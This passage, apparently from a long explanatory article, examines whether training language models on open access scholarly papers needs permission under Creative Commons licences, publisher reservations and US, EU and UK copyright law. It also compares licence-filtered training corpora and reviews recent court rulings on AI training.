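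Open access does not always include permission for AI use. Ong reports that MIT Press puts a clause against AI training in the PDFs of its open access books.

### Credit, ownership and copies elsewhere

Elsevier requires anyone who mines a CC BY article to give credit. The licence requires credit only when the material is shared, so a developer who keeps the corpus private doesn't have to give it. Elsevier's wording closely follows the short summary that Creative Commons displays for general readers, which leaves out this detail. Elsevier may mean only to restate the licence, and its statement that the author's licence determines mining permissions supports that reading. If so, the licence's own text prevails, and Elsevier's page adds no duty to give credit for mining alone.

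A more serious objection is that Article 4 gives the power to reserve to rightholders, and open access authors often keep their copyright. The *TDM Reservation Protocol Working Pad* does not address this and treats reservation as the prerogative of "content rightsholders, i.e. publishers".

Publishers' contracts give them a better answer to the objection that they are not rightholders. According to Elsevier's guide for authors, *Copyright*, authors who choose CC BY-NC or CC BY-NC-ND keep their copyright but agree that only Elsevier may license others to reuse the article commercially, for which it may charge a fee. Elsevier therefore controls the commercial rights that the reservation protects, and has a reasonable claim to count as a rightholder. It has no such exclusive right under CC BY, but a reservation would not stop a developer there anyway. The objection is strongest against a publisher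 with only a non-exclusive licence, or an exclusive one too narrow to cover mining.

This arrangement may surprise authors who choose an NC licence to keep companies from using their work. Under Elsevier's terms, that choice lets Elsevier sell commercial permissions, and the authors cannot grant a company free permission.

A further problem is that copies on other sites may carry no notice. Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center asks in The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) whether a preprint server must reserve mining rights too, or whether a reservation on the published version is enough. He also considers a site that posts technical standards against their owners' wishes, which a US appeals court allowed in 2023. Such a site is unlikely to reserve rights for the owners. Kaufman doubts that a European court would treat the lack of a reservation there as a waiver, but calls the question "murky".

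Elsevier's *Supplemental terms and conditions* apply the author's chosen licence to the copies of open access articles in PubMed Central as well, but do not mention a mining reservation. Its *Terms and Conditions for use of Elsevier content in PubMed Central (PMC)* license the author manuscripts that Elsevier deposits there under CC BY-NC-ND. A developer who finds either kind of copy learns its licence but may not learn of the reservation.

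In a developers' forum post, *Licensing for text and data mining (TDM)*, Stühmer (2026) asked Europe PMC, the European counterpart of PubMed Central, which articles in its bulk downloads were licensed for mining. A staff member replied that all of them were free to mine because they were CC BY or CC0 works, but that users were still responsible for complying with copyright.

STM proposes attaching the signal to the article instead of the website, through metadata in the PDF and the DOI record. It also suggests that publishers evaluate the International Standard Content Code, which derives identifiers from the content and has registries that could store the reservation. These measures help only if developers check them. A developer who downloads PubMed Central's XML, or receives the paper as plain text in someone else's corpus, won't see the metadata in the PDF.

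### The illustrative paper

In the invented example, the publishers' argument is strongest for the copy on the journal's website. If the footer is a valid reservation, a company copying that article in the EU cannot rely on Article 4, and CC BY-NC-ND gives it no commercial permission, so it would need to buy a licence. But if the footer is the publisher's only signal, a crawler that follows TDMRep will find no TDMRep value and treat the article as unmarked.

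The publisher must also show that it has the right to reserve mining. The authors kept the copyright and gave it an exclusive licence "to publish". If their contract, like Elsevier's, also gives the publisher exclusive control of commercial reuse, its position is strong. If the contract covers only publication, the right to reserve mining may belong to the authors.

The PubMed Central copy has the same text and licence but no footer. The company can use that copy under Article 4 unless another notice covers it or the footer's reservation applies to every copy of the article.

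The arXiv preprint is out of the publisher's reach, because reserving rights in the later version cannot withdraw the preprint's CC BY permission.

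## The view that developers should follow the licence whatever the law requires

Some developers follow the licence when they build training corpora, without waiting for courts to settle whether it binds them. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example, a Dutch project whose developers start from the principle that they should have the copyright holder's permission, through written consent or a permissive licence. Where the law is unclear, they leave the text out, assuming that most of its owners did not intend it for training.

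Others reach a similar rule for different reasons. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed and public domain text, note first that people who publish on the web have rarely agreed to the use of their text in training, and that many sites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. Kandpal and colleagues concede that an author who chose an open licence may not have had language models in mind either. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, put more weight on being able to publish the data. They list datasets and models that disappeared after complaints from rightholders, including the Books3 book collection and the Dutch model GEITje. They wanted a corpus that people could distribute without relying on fair use.

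The Swiss project Apertus follows the rule only in part. Its language models come from two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, which publish the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they check licences for computer code and for the example conversations they use after pretraining. For web text, which makes up most of the pretraining corpus, they check robots.txt instead. They removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4% of the multilingual ones. The check therefore keeps or removes an article according to its site's crawler policy, whether its licence is CC BY or CC BY-NC.

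| Corpus | Creative Commons terms accepted | How the builders check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Pile | CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA | Licence metadata, and a manual review of the largest websites |
| Common Corpus | CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA | For papers, mostly licence labels in the index OpenAlex |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | CC0, CC BY | For web pages, licence marks in headers and footers, then manual filtering |
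| Apertus, web text | Any | robots.txt |
| Apertus, data used after pretraining | Terms that allow redistribution and commercial use, excluding SA | Manual selection, then software filters |

### What each element would require

Creative Commons offers practical advice in its 2025 primer to developers who want to follow its licences even where copyright may not require it.

For BY, a link to the source of the training dataset could be enough. If a system looks up documents while answering, Creative Commons would prefer a link to the particular work beside the answer. Kandpal and colleagues point out that crediting authors in a redistributed corpus is fairly easy, while tracing a model's output to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem. A link to the dataset is therefore about as much as most developers can offer, and it does little for authors if the developer keeps the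 dataset private.

A developer who publicly shares a model or its outputs would put them under the same licence as the ShareAlike works. For NonCommercial works, no stage from the first copy to the release of the model could be for commercial gain. The developer would leave NoDerivatives works out of the training data.

Creative Commons warns that this advice "is likely to lead to overcompliance" with both copyright law and the licences, because it assumes the most restrictive reading. The advice on ND papers is the clearest example of overcompliance, since version 4.0 of the licence would let a company train on an ND paper if it did not share the model. The advice on NC papers is much closer to what the licence requires.

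None of the corpora follows this advice exactly. Kandpal and colleagues exclude NC papers, which a non-commercial project could use under the primer's advice, but they accept SA text, including Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. A developer who took the primer literally would have to release any model trained on the whole Common Pile under CC BY-SA. Van Oort and colleagues exclude SA text because they think that duty could be undesirable for a commercial model. This ruled out Wikipedia, which they replaced with Dutch sentences they generated from Wikidata, a CC0 database of facts.

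Mixing licences makes the literal reading harder still. CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA each require adaptations to carry the same licence as the original, so if a model were an adaptation of papers under both, its developer could not share it without breaking one of them.

### Whether ShareAlike can reach a trained model

ShareAlike can bind the developer of a model only if training needs permission, the model counts as adapted material, and the developer shares the model. In the EU, a developer who can rely on a mining exception doesn't need permission, so ShareAlike doesn't bind them.

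Even where training needs permission, it is doubtful that a model counts as adapted material. Szkalej and Senftleben note that copyright in the original protects the portions of an adaptation that derive from it. Such a portion is hard to identify in a model's weights unless the model has memorised a passage. They also find a problem in the licences' rule on technical changes of format.

Van Oort and colleagues assume the opposite. They argue that training transforms a text by changing the weights, and they cite studies in which models memorised parts of their training data. These studies support only the narrower claim that a model able to reproduce a paper may contain a copy or adaptation of it. They are not evidence about the thousands of other papers that left no recoverable passage.

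Developers can also reduce memorisation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with the Goldfish objective, which left about 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. In their tests, this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The argument from memorisation is much weaker for a model trained this way.

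Szkalej and Senftleben distinguish AI output that uses only unprotected ideas, concepts or styles from output that shows protected traces of the training material. ShareAlike (SA) terms do not apply to the first kind, since copyright does not cover it. For SA terms to apply to outputs generally, developers would have to accept a new licence and pass its duties on to their users through a chain of contracts.

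Some licences address models directly. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which presents a Tamil language model, describes text from a tool that converts scanned pages. The tool's licence treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. Creative Commons licences have no such clause. The Agaram developers take the position that a model is neither a copy nor an adaptation of its training data, but acknowledge that the law is not settled. Their position would answer a ShareAlike claim but not fully answer a NonCommercial claim, because the copying before training may itself need permission.

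### How much scholarly text survives the filter

The Common Pile contains three sets of full papers. The largest is the openly licensed part of peS2o, with 6.3 million papers. PubMed Central supplied another 4.07 million; the archive now holds 11.8 million articles. Kandpal and colleagues could take 321,336 of arXiv's more than 2.4 million papers, or about 13%. They also took every arXiv abstract, since all of them are under CC0. Later cleaning left 6.1 million papers from peS2o, 3.8 million from PubMed Central and 304,000 from arXiv.

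About 97% of the surviving peS2o papers are under CC BY. The filter also favours some fields over others, so a model trained on these papers gets far more clinical research than legal scholarship. Medicine accounts for about 2.4 million of the papers, compared with 136,000 in mathematics, 31,000 in law and 27,000 in art, though one paper can belong to several fields.

Even so, papers and abstracts make up about a third of the tokens in the models' main training mixture, because Kandpal and colleagues repeated the sources they judged most useful.

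Common Corpus has more scientific text, with 19.2 million documents and 281 billion of its about two trillion tokens. This text includes theses, book reviews and clinical trials as well as papers, and roughly 85% of the documents are in English. Common Corpus also accepts OpenAlex's licence labels, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected, so some of the extra text is probably there because its licences were checked less strictly.

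Smaller projects lose a similar share. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), only 1,431 of 2,657 training articles, or 54%, passed the licence filter. The rest had NC, ND or SA terms, publishers' own terms, or no stated licence.

### How the resulting models perform

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, called Comma, on the Common Pile and compared them with models trained on the same amount of mostly unlicensed text. Each model has seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), except Qwen3, which has eight billion. The score is a model's average over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

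| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

With equal training, then, the openly licensed text did well. Comma was especially good at programming but did poorly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The version with less training scored 62.6 on it, and LLaMA scored 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues suspect the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies.

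In a more controlled experiment, Kandpal and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on FineWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages chosen without regard to licence, had an average score of 43.7, compared with 40.8 for the Common Pile model and 37.6 for the Common Corpus model. On MMLU, which tests academic subjects, the Common Pile model scored slightly higher than the FineWeb model, at 29.5 against 29.1. This would be expected if scholarly papers are the part of the open web that licence filtering preserves best.

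*Anchored Decoding* (2026) provides further evidence with a successor model, TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained only on the Common Pile. TinyComma scored best among the open models of about its size that the researchers tested.

The difficulty with this view is the shortage of openly licensed text. The larger Comma model was trained on two trillion tokens, but the second trillion largely repeated the first, and some sources were used up to 16 times. Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens, and no corpus of openly licensed text is close to that size. Langlais and colleagues say their own two trillion tokens suit only small models. Their model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 0.797 on a grammar test, against 0.799 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, but 0.526 against 0.594 on choosing the right ending for a story.

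Licence filtering can also reduce a model's accuracy when applied after pretraining. Hernández-Cano and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model on a set of example conversations, with and without those whose licences failed their test. Removing those conversations lowered accuracy on a strictly scored version of MMLU from 51.3% to 25.3%. Under another scoring method, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 39.1%, so part of the loss may come from how the model formats its answers. Results on school mathematics and one programming test improved slightly.

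Following robots.txt seems to reduce performance less, except perhaps in medicine. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages from sites that block AI crawlers. On general knowledge, the model that respected the blocks averaged 42.8 and the other averaged 42.5. They then continued training a compliant model, adding back pages from blocked medical sites. After 1.7 trillion tokens, it scored 63.0 on questions from biomedical papers, compared with 61.4 without those pages. A similar test after 100 billion tokens found no gain on those questions, so the effect is modest and may depend on how long the model trains.

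### Wrong labels, looser licences and lost credit

Developers can follow a paper's licence only if they know what it is. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "licence laundering" for when someone, typically not the copyright holder, redistributes a work under the wrong licence. To avoid this, they tried to use only sources where the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. But the labels for peS2o, their largest source of papers, came from Semantic Scholar, an index like OpenAlex. They accept that some wrongly labelled text may have been included.

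Automatic detection misses some open licences and misreads the scope of others. A search for the words "CC BY" misses the many pages that show the licence only as an image badge. It also accepts pages where the licence covers a single picture or, in an example from van Oort and colleagues, only the site's icons. Some pages carry both "all rights reserved" and CC BY notices, which contradict each other. When Kandpal and colleagues manually checked the 1,000 websites that contributed the most text, they could confirm that all the text was openly licensed for only 537.

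Relicensing hides the original terms from the next user. The Agaram developers used a Tamil dataset labelled GPL-3.0, a software licence that permits commercial use. The dataset derives from Stanford's Alpaca dataset, which is under CC BY-NC. Alpaca's creators also ask that models trained on it be used only for research. A developer who read only the newer label would have no reason to suspect a restriction. Hernández-Cano and colleagues check for this by comparing a collection's licence with those of its component datasets, and they drop any invalidly relicensed material.

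Cleaning can remove the information that a careful developer needs to give credit. Kandpal and colleagues strip repeated boilerplate, including licence statements, from some sources before training. They don't apply that step to arXiv, peS2o or PubMed Central, so licence lines in those papers should remain if text extraction kept them.

Common Corpus keeps a licence field and an identifier with each document, and the identifier often leads back to the original. But its creator field names the institution that published, collected or curated the document, so it does not give authors the credit that BY requires. Its privacy filter also replaces web addresses with invented ones, which could corrupt a DOI or licence link inside a paper.

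### Does restraint only handicap the careful?

If public projects follow every licence while companies ignore licences, the public projects get less data and the authors gain little. In *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, says that full openness rules out some data and that this affects performance. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that models with fully public data trail those with only public weights by a few months.

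Neither estimate shows how much of the gap comes from following licences, since the leading companies also have far more computing power. Controlled experiments suggest that filtering by licence explains a modest part of the gap for small models, but nobody has run these experiments at the scale of the largest models.

Supporters answer partly that developers need not compete with frontier models. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which announces the model's July update, project leader Imanol Schlag says the aim is trustworthy and transparent AI, not competition with private companies' frontier models. This aim has attracted some users, including the canton of Ticino, which translates official documents with Apertus, and AI Singapore, which wanted a model whose training data it could inspect. Kandpal and colleagues add that the amount of openly licensed text is growing quickly, with about half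 of the Common Pile dating from 2020 or later.

Kandpal and colleagues' better answer is that developers who use unlicensed text cannot freely share their datasets. They note that copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, an influential earlier corpus. A public-interest project that wants others to check or reuse its data therefore has a practical reason to respect licences, whatever its competitors do. This reason is weaker for papers that a project trains on but does not republish.

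*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* describes a developer who used that difference. One version of the model, trained on all 2,657 articles, stays private because the developer found no settled answer on whether its weights could be openly licensed. The released version was fine-tuned for its main task only on the 1,431 permissively licensed articles. The separation is incomplete, because the word statistics used to select passages and the model's starting weights both come partly from articles or abstracts outside that set.

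### The illustrative paper

For the invented paper, the Common Pile's rule selects the arXiv preprint, which is under CC BY, and the abstract, which is under CC0. It rejects the final article, both on the journal's site and in PubMed Central, because CC BY-NC-ND prohibits commercial use and the sharing of adaptations. The publisher's footer does not affect these results, but incorrect metadata could. An index that treats the preprint and the article as one work could attach the preprint's CC BY label to the final text.

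Apertus's rule could lead to a different result. The project does not check a web page's footer or licence, so it would keep the final article in its training data if the journal's site did not block AI crawlers in robots.txt. It would exclude the preprint if arXiv blocked them, despite the preprint's CC BY licence.

The company in the example would lose little by following the licence. It would train on the preprint, credit the four authors through a public list of sources, and do without the changes made in peer review. If the authors had posted no preprint, the company would have to do without the full text or buy permission. If they had posted it under CC BY-SA, the company would, on the primer's cautious advice, have to release its model under that licence if it shared the model publicly. Van Oort and colleagues would avoid this by leaving the paper out.

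## Does training on published papers need permission at all?

A developer has to copy a paper before training on it, so it needs permission unless a copyright exception excuses the copies. Each country's law governs the copying done in its territory, so the same company could need permission in London but not in Tokyo.

### The four fair use factors

In the United States the answer depends on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

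- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original
- the nature of the work, since courts excuse the copying of factual writing more readily than the copying of fiction
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the work's market, including markets the rightholder could reasonably develop

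Courts usually give most weight to the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. For journal articles, the nature of the work should favour the developer, because an article that reports an experiment is mostly factual. The amount copied counts against the developer, because it copies the whole article, but courts also ask whether the purpose required that much copying and how much of the text reaches the public.

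The best precedent for mining in general is Authors Guild v. Google, which the Second Circuit decided in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million books without permission so that people could search them, see short snippets and count how often words appeared over time. The court found this fair use because the service gave information about the books without supplying a substitute for them. Ordinary text mining, such as searching 100,000 articles for mentions of a gene, fits that reasoning well. It is less clear whether the reasoning covers language models, because they also write text.

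### Rulings on AI training

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, was building a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions. The district court held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit affirmed that decision on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026).

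The court treated Thomson Reuters v. ROSS as an ordinary copyright case. ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters' own, and it wanted to replace Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched. ROSS lost even though its customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns.

According to the law firm Klehr Harrison, the district judge found that two of the fair-use factors, the purpose and the market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters, and that the other two, the nature of the headnotes and the amount copied, favoured ROSS. He also counted harm to a potential market for headnotes as AI training data, which is the part of the ruling that plaintiffs in other AI cases most want to use.

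The reach of the appeal ruling is uncertain. Montgomery-Reeves points out that ROSS's system was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect parties to test her reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases. Madigan (2026) takes the rightsholders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

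For scholarly papers, the ruling probably matters most to developers of specialised tools. A general chatbot doesn't publish new research as a journal does. A company that trains on journals to sell a literature search tool to university libraries is much closer to ROSS's position, because publishers sell such tools too. The ruling also makes it hard to argue that scientific prose is too factual to protect. Thomson Reuters' headnotes qualified for copyright even though its editors generally follow the court's own wording and aim for no more than 800 characters.

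Two federal district judges in California had already ruled on generative models in June 2025, and both excused the training. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over books used to train Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and therefore fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Alsup also excused the scanning, but not the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent library whether or not it trained on them. Anthropic then settled with a class of rightholders for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

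Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. He made clear that they lost because their evidence was inadequate. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests got it to produce no more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, but he rejected this as circular. He thought their better argument, which they barely made, was that a model can flood the market with competing works and so reduce sales of the originals. He expected training without permission to be illegal in many circumstances. Alsup had dismissed the market-flooding argument, comparing it to a complaint that schoolchildren taught to write well might compete with authors.

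The flooding argument applies poorly to research papers. A reader who needs a particular trial result can't substitute another paper on the same drug, whether a person or a model wrote it. Review articles and textbooks are more exposed, since a model's summary can serve much of the same purpose.

The two judges also disagreed about piracy, because Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of the training they were for. The disagreement matters less for open access papers, which a developer can download from the publisher or PubMed Central instead of a pirate site. A CC BY paper keeps its licence even in a pirate library, since section 2(a)(5) of the legal code offers the licence to every recipient.

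### Photocopied journals and lost licence fees

The closest US precedent on journal articles is American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, which the Second Circuit decided in 1994. Publishers sued the oil company because its researchers routinely photocopied articles from journals to which it subscribed. The parties tried the case on the files of one scientist, Donald Chickering, who had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. The court agreed with Texaco that the articles were factual but ruled against it on the other fair-use factors. Chickering had copied the articles whole, mostly to keep for later, which saved Texaco from buying more copies.

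The publishers couldn't show that they had lost many subscriptions, but they could show lost licence fees, because the Copyright Clearance Center already sold companies permission to photocopy. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, calling this reasoning circular because publishers are owed a fee only if the copying is not fair use, so a lost fee can't prove that the copying was unfair. The majority replied that it counted only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and that a use is more likely to be fair where there is no convenient way to pay for it.

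Alsup and Chhabria both refused to extend this reasoning to training. The US Copyright Office took a view closer to the Texaco ruling in its 2025 report, concluding that fair use is less likely where developers can buy suitable licences. The Texaco ruling binds federal trial courts in New York but not in California.

Texaco also suggests that an article's licence could affect the fair use analysis. Under Elsevier's terms, only Elsevier may license its CC BY-NC articles for commercial reuse, and the Royal Society of Chemistry already offers companies licences to train on its journals. A company that trains on such articles without paying deprives the publisher of a possible fee. The publisher of a CC BY article loses no fee, because the licence already allows commercial copying for free. Hinchliffe is right that an NC term forbids nothing where fair use applies, but the term may help a publisher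 show that fair use doesn't apply.

None of the AI rulings so far deals with this argument, and it has weak points. It depends on a real market, and a researcher who posts a preprint under CC BY-NC, with no agent and no price list, has much less evidence of one than Elsevier does. The claim for an NC paper is also no stronger than for an article under full copyright, and perhaps slightly weaker, because anyone can already read the paper for free and the publisher has few sales of access to lose.

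Authors who publish under CC BY still have some claim to harm. In Jacobsen v. Katzer, the Federal Circuit recognised that people who license their work for free can still gain economically from doing so, for example through reputation. But CC BY doesn't require a company to give credit if it never shares the paper, so lost credit would be a weak basis for claiming market harm from training alone.

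### Academic publishers go to court

Elsevier is the first scientific publisher to join a class action against Meta, according to *Researchers don’t want any settlement between Meta and Elsevier* (Hochstrasser, 2026). It sued on 5 May 2026 with Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Meta knowingly used file-sharing networks to take millions of books and journal articles from pirate sites. They also object to copies from scraped web datasets and to copying during training.

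The sample works include five Elsevier journal articles. Authors Alliance's *Surprise* (2026) points out that one of them, on a rare liver tumour, had funding from the US National Institutes of Health and is free to read on PubMed Central. The proposed class covers owners of registered copyrights in books with an ISBN and in journal articles with a DOI or ISSN, if Meta used the work "without authorization". To decide who belongs to the class, the court may therefore have to decide whether a Creative Commons licence authorises commercial training, which Authors Alliance regards as unresolved. Going by the text of the licences, CC BY authorises the private copying and CC BY-NC does not. The plaintiffs also make a separate claim that Meta stripped out copyright notices.

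Many open access papers may fall outside the class because US law requires the owner of a US work to register it before suing. Journal publishers often register whole issues at once, but such a registration covers an individual article only if the issue was its first publication and the claimant fully owns it. Authors Alliance's *Elsevier is Suing Meta For Whom?* (2026) argues that many articles will fail the first condition because their authors had already posted a preprint on a site such as arXiv, which may count as first publication. Articles whose authors kept their copyright fail the second condition, since the publisher doesn't fully own them. The authors in the invented example posted a preprint and kept their copyright. If their paper is a US work and nobody registered it separately, they can't sue in the United States until somebody does, even if fair use fails.

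The case moved from New York to California in September 2026, according to *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. On 22 October Chhabria ruled that the suit was related to Kadrey, which puts it on track to join the other book-piracy cases against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026). If he hears it, Elsevier will face a judge who has already rejected lost licence fees as proof of harm but has also told future plaintiffs what evidence he would like to see.

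Elsevier, Hachette, Cengage and Turow also sued Google in July 2026 over its Gemini models (Katz, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*, 2026). They filed in New York and accuse Google of using their content to compete with them through detailed summaries (MediaPost, *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google*, 2026). This accusation resembles the argument that succeeded against ROSS. Texaco would also be binding in New York, so the lost-fee argument has a better chance there than in California.

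Academics disagree about whether to welcome these suits. David Hansen, who directs Authors Alliance, told Hochstrasser that many academic authors won't want Elsevier to represent them. He fears a settlement that lets Meta train on licensed Elsevier content with little benefit to researchers. Alina Trapova, who lectures in intellectual property law at UCL, is more positive, and says in Times Higher Education's *‘Open season’ on scholars’ rights if Elsevier loses Meta fight* that Elsevier now seems to be fighting for authors' rights.

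### The two mining exceptions in EU law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires every member state to adopt two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers mining for scientific research, and Article 4 covers mining for any purpose.

To qualify as a research organisation under Article 3, a body must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Qualifying organisations may keep their copies for scientific research, including to verify results.

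A company that relies on Article 4 may keep its copies only as long as the mining requires. The German litigation over LAION, a non-profit that built a dataset of images and captions, is mainly about what form a rightholder's reservation must take.

Open access papers easily meet the lawful access condition in both articles, because lawful access, under the directive's preamble, includes access to content that is freely available online. A copy of a subscription paper on a pirate site does not meet the condition.

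A university can download CC BY-NC-ND papers under Article 3 and train on them even if their licences forbid it. But neither article covers publishing the copies, so the university must rely on the licence if it wants to post the cleaned corpus online. Giving the corpus to a company to train a commercial model would also go beyond the purpose for which Article 3 allows the copies. This partly explains why builders who want to publish their data, such as Langlais and colleagues, filter by licence even in Europe.

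### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

Whether "text and data mining" includes training a generative model is disputed. One argument against including it is that mining produces information about texts, while a generative model learns from the authors' wording and produces text that competes with theirs. One argument for including it is that the directive's definition covers "any automated analytical technique" that generates information such as patterns and correlations. The EU's 2024 AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 didn't apply to training.

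A Hungarian case has brought the question to the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs news websites, sued Google in Budapest because Gemini had drawn on its articles when answering users. It also alleged that Google had trained Gemini's models on them. The Hungarian judges asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of which were whether training reproduces the articles and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls the Article 4 question the "billion-euro question" but says its connection to the facts is spurious at best. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, said the facts of the reference were unclear and urged the Court to be cautious.

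Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court independently before it decides, recommended on 3 November 2026 that the Court reject both training questions as hypothetical. Like Company invoked a right that belongs to press publishers and covers only the online use of their publications, and in his view training is not an online use. There is also no evidence that Google trained on these particular articles.

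He then answers the training questions anyway. According to the Court's Spanish-language press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that the mining exception generally permits the free use of protected works to train a language model. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that training involves reproduction, which is why a developer needs the exception. He also finds that the exception, read this way, passes the "three-step test", which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm the rightholder. Publishers who now sell training licences could reply that selling them is normal exploitation, which is the European counterpart of the argument from Texaco.

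The opinion doesn't bind the Court, whose judges began deliberating on 3 November and will give judgment later. Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. If the Court follows his main recommendation, it won't rule on training, and his analysis will have only persuasive weight with national judges.

The directive excludes scientific journals from the press publishers' right, so a journal publisher couldn't bring Like Company's claim and would have to rely on copyright. But the opinion's analysis of the mining exception covers protected works in general, including articles. On that analysis, a company in the EU that trains on an open access paper does not need permission unless someone has validly reserved the right to mine it.

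### GEMA v OpenAI and memorised text

The Munich Regional Court has reached what looks like the opposite result. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled largely for GEMA. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics stored in a model's weights are a reproduction even though they exist there only as numbers. It held that the mining exception covers the copies a developer makes to analyse texts, such as those in a training corpus, but not a model that keeps the text itself, because that goes beyond analysis and takes over the work. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because users had simply asked for the lyrics.

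The two positions are largely compatible. Szpunar says that the exception generally covers training, and the Munich judges didn't dispute that it can cover the preparation of a corpus. They objected to one outcome of training, the stored copy. A conflict would arise if the Court of Justice held that the exception also covers memorised text. The Munich decision is a first-instance judgment, and courts elsewhere in Europe need not follow it.

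Song lyrics are an extreme case because they are short and repeated on hundreds of web pages, so the same words recur many times in the training data. A research paper is long, and its full text usually appears in a few places, which developers reduce further by removing duplicates. Abstracts are more likely to be memorised because every index copies them, as are famous papers that other texts quote at length. Under the Munich reasoning, anyone claiming infringement of an ordinary paper would have to show that the model can reproduce a substantial part of it. Few could, so for most papers the mining exception would still determine whether training needs permission.

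### Other countries

Since 2014, the United Kingdom has had a mining exception that lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis. The exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a model to sell can't use it. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, like the EU's, and musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against it.

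In Getty Images v Stability AI, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London did not rule on whether training needs permission. Getty had dropped that claim because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The judge rejected its claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy", because the model's weights had never stored Getty's photographs. A week later the Munich court found a copy in OpenAI's weights. The evidence differed, since GEMA could get the model to output its lyrics on demand, but the judges also seem to disagree about what storing a work means.

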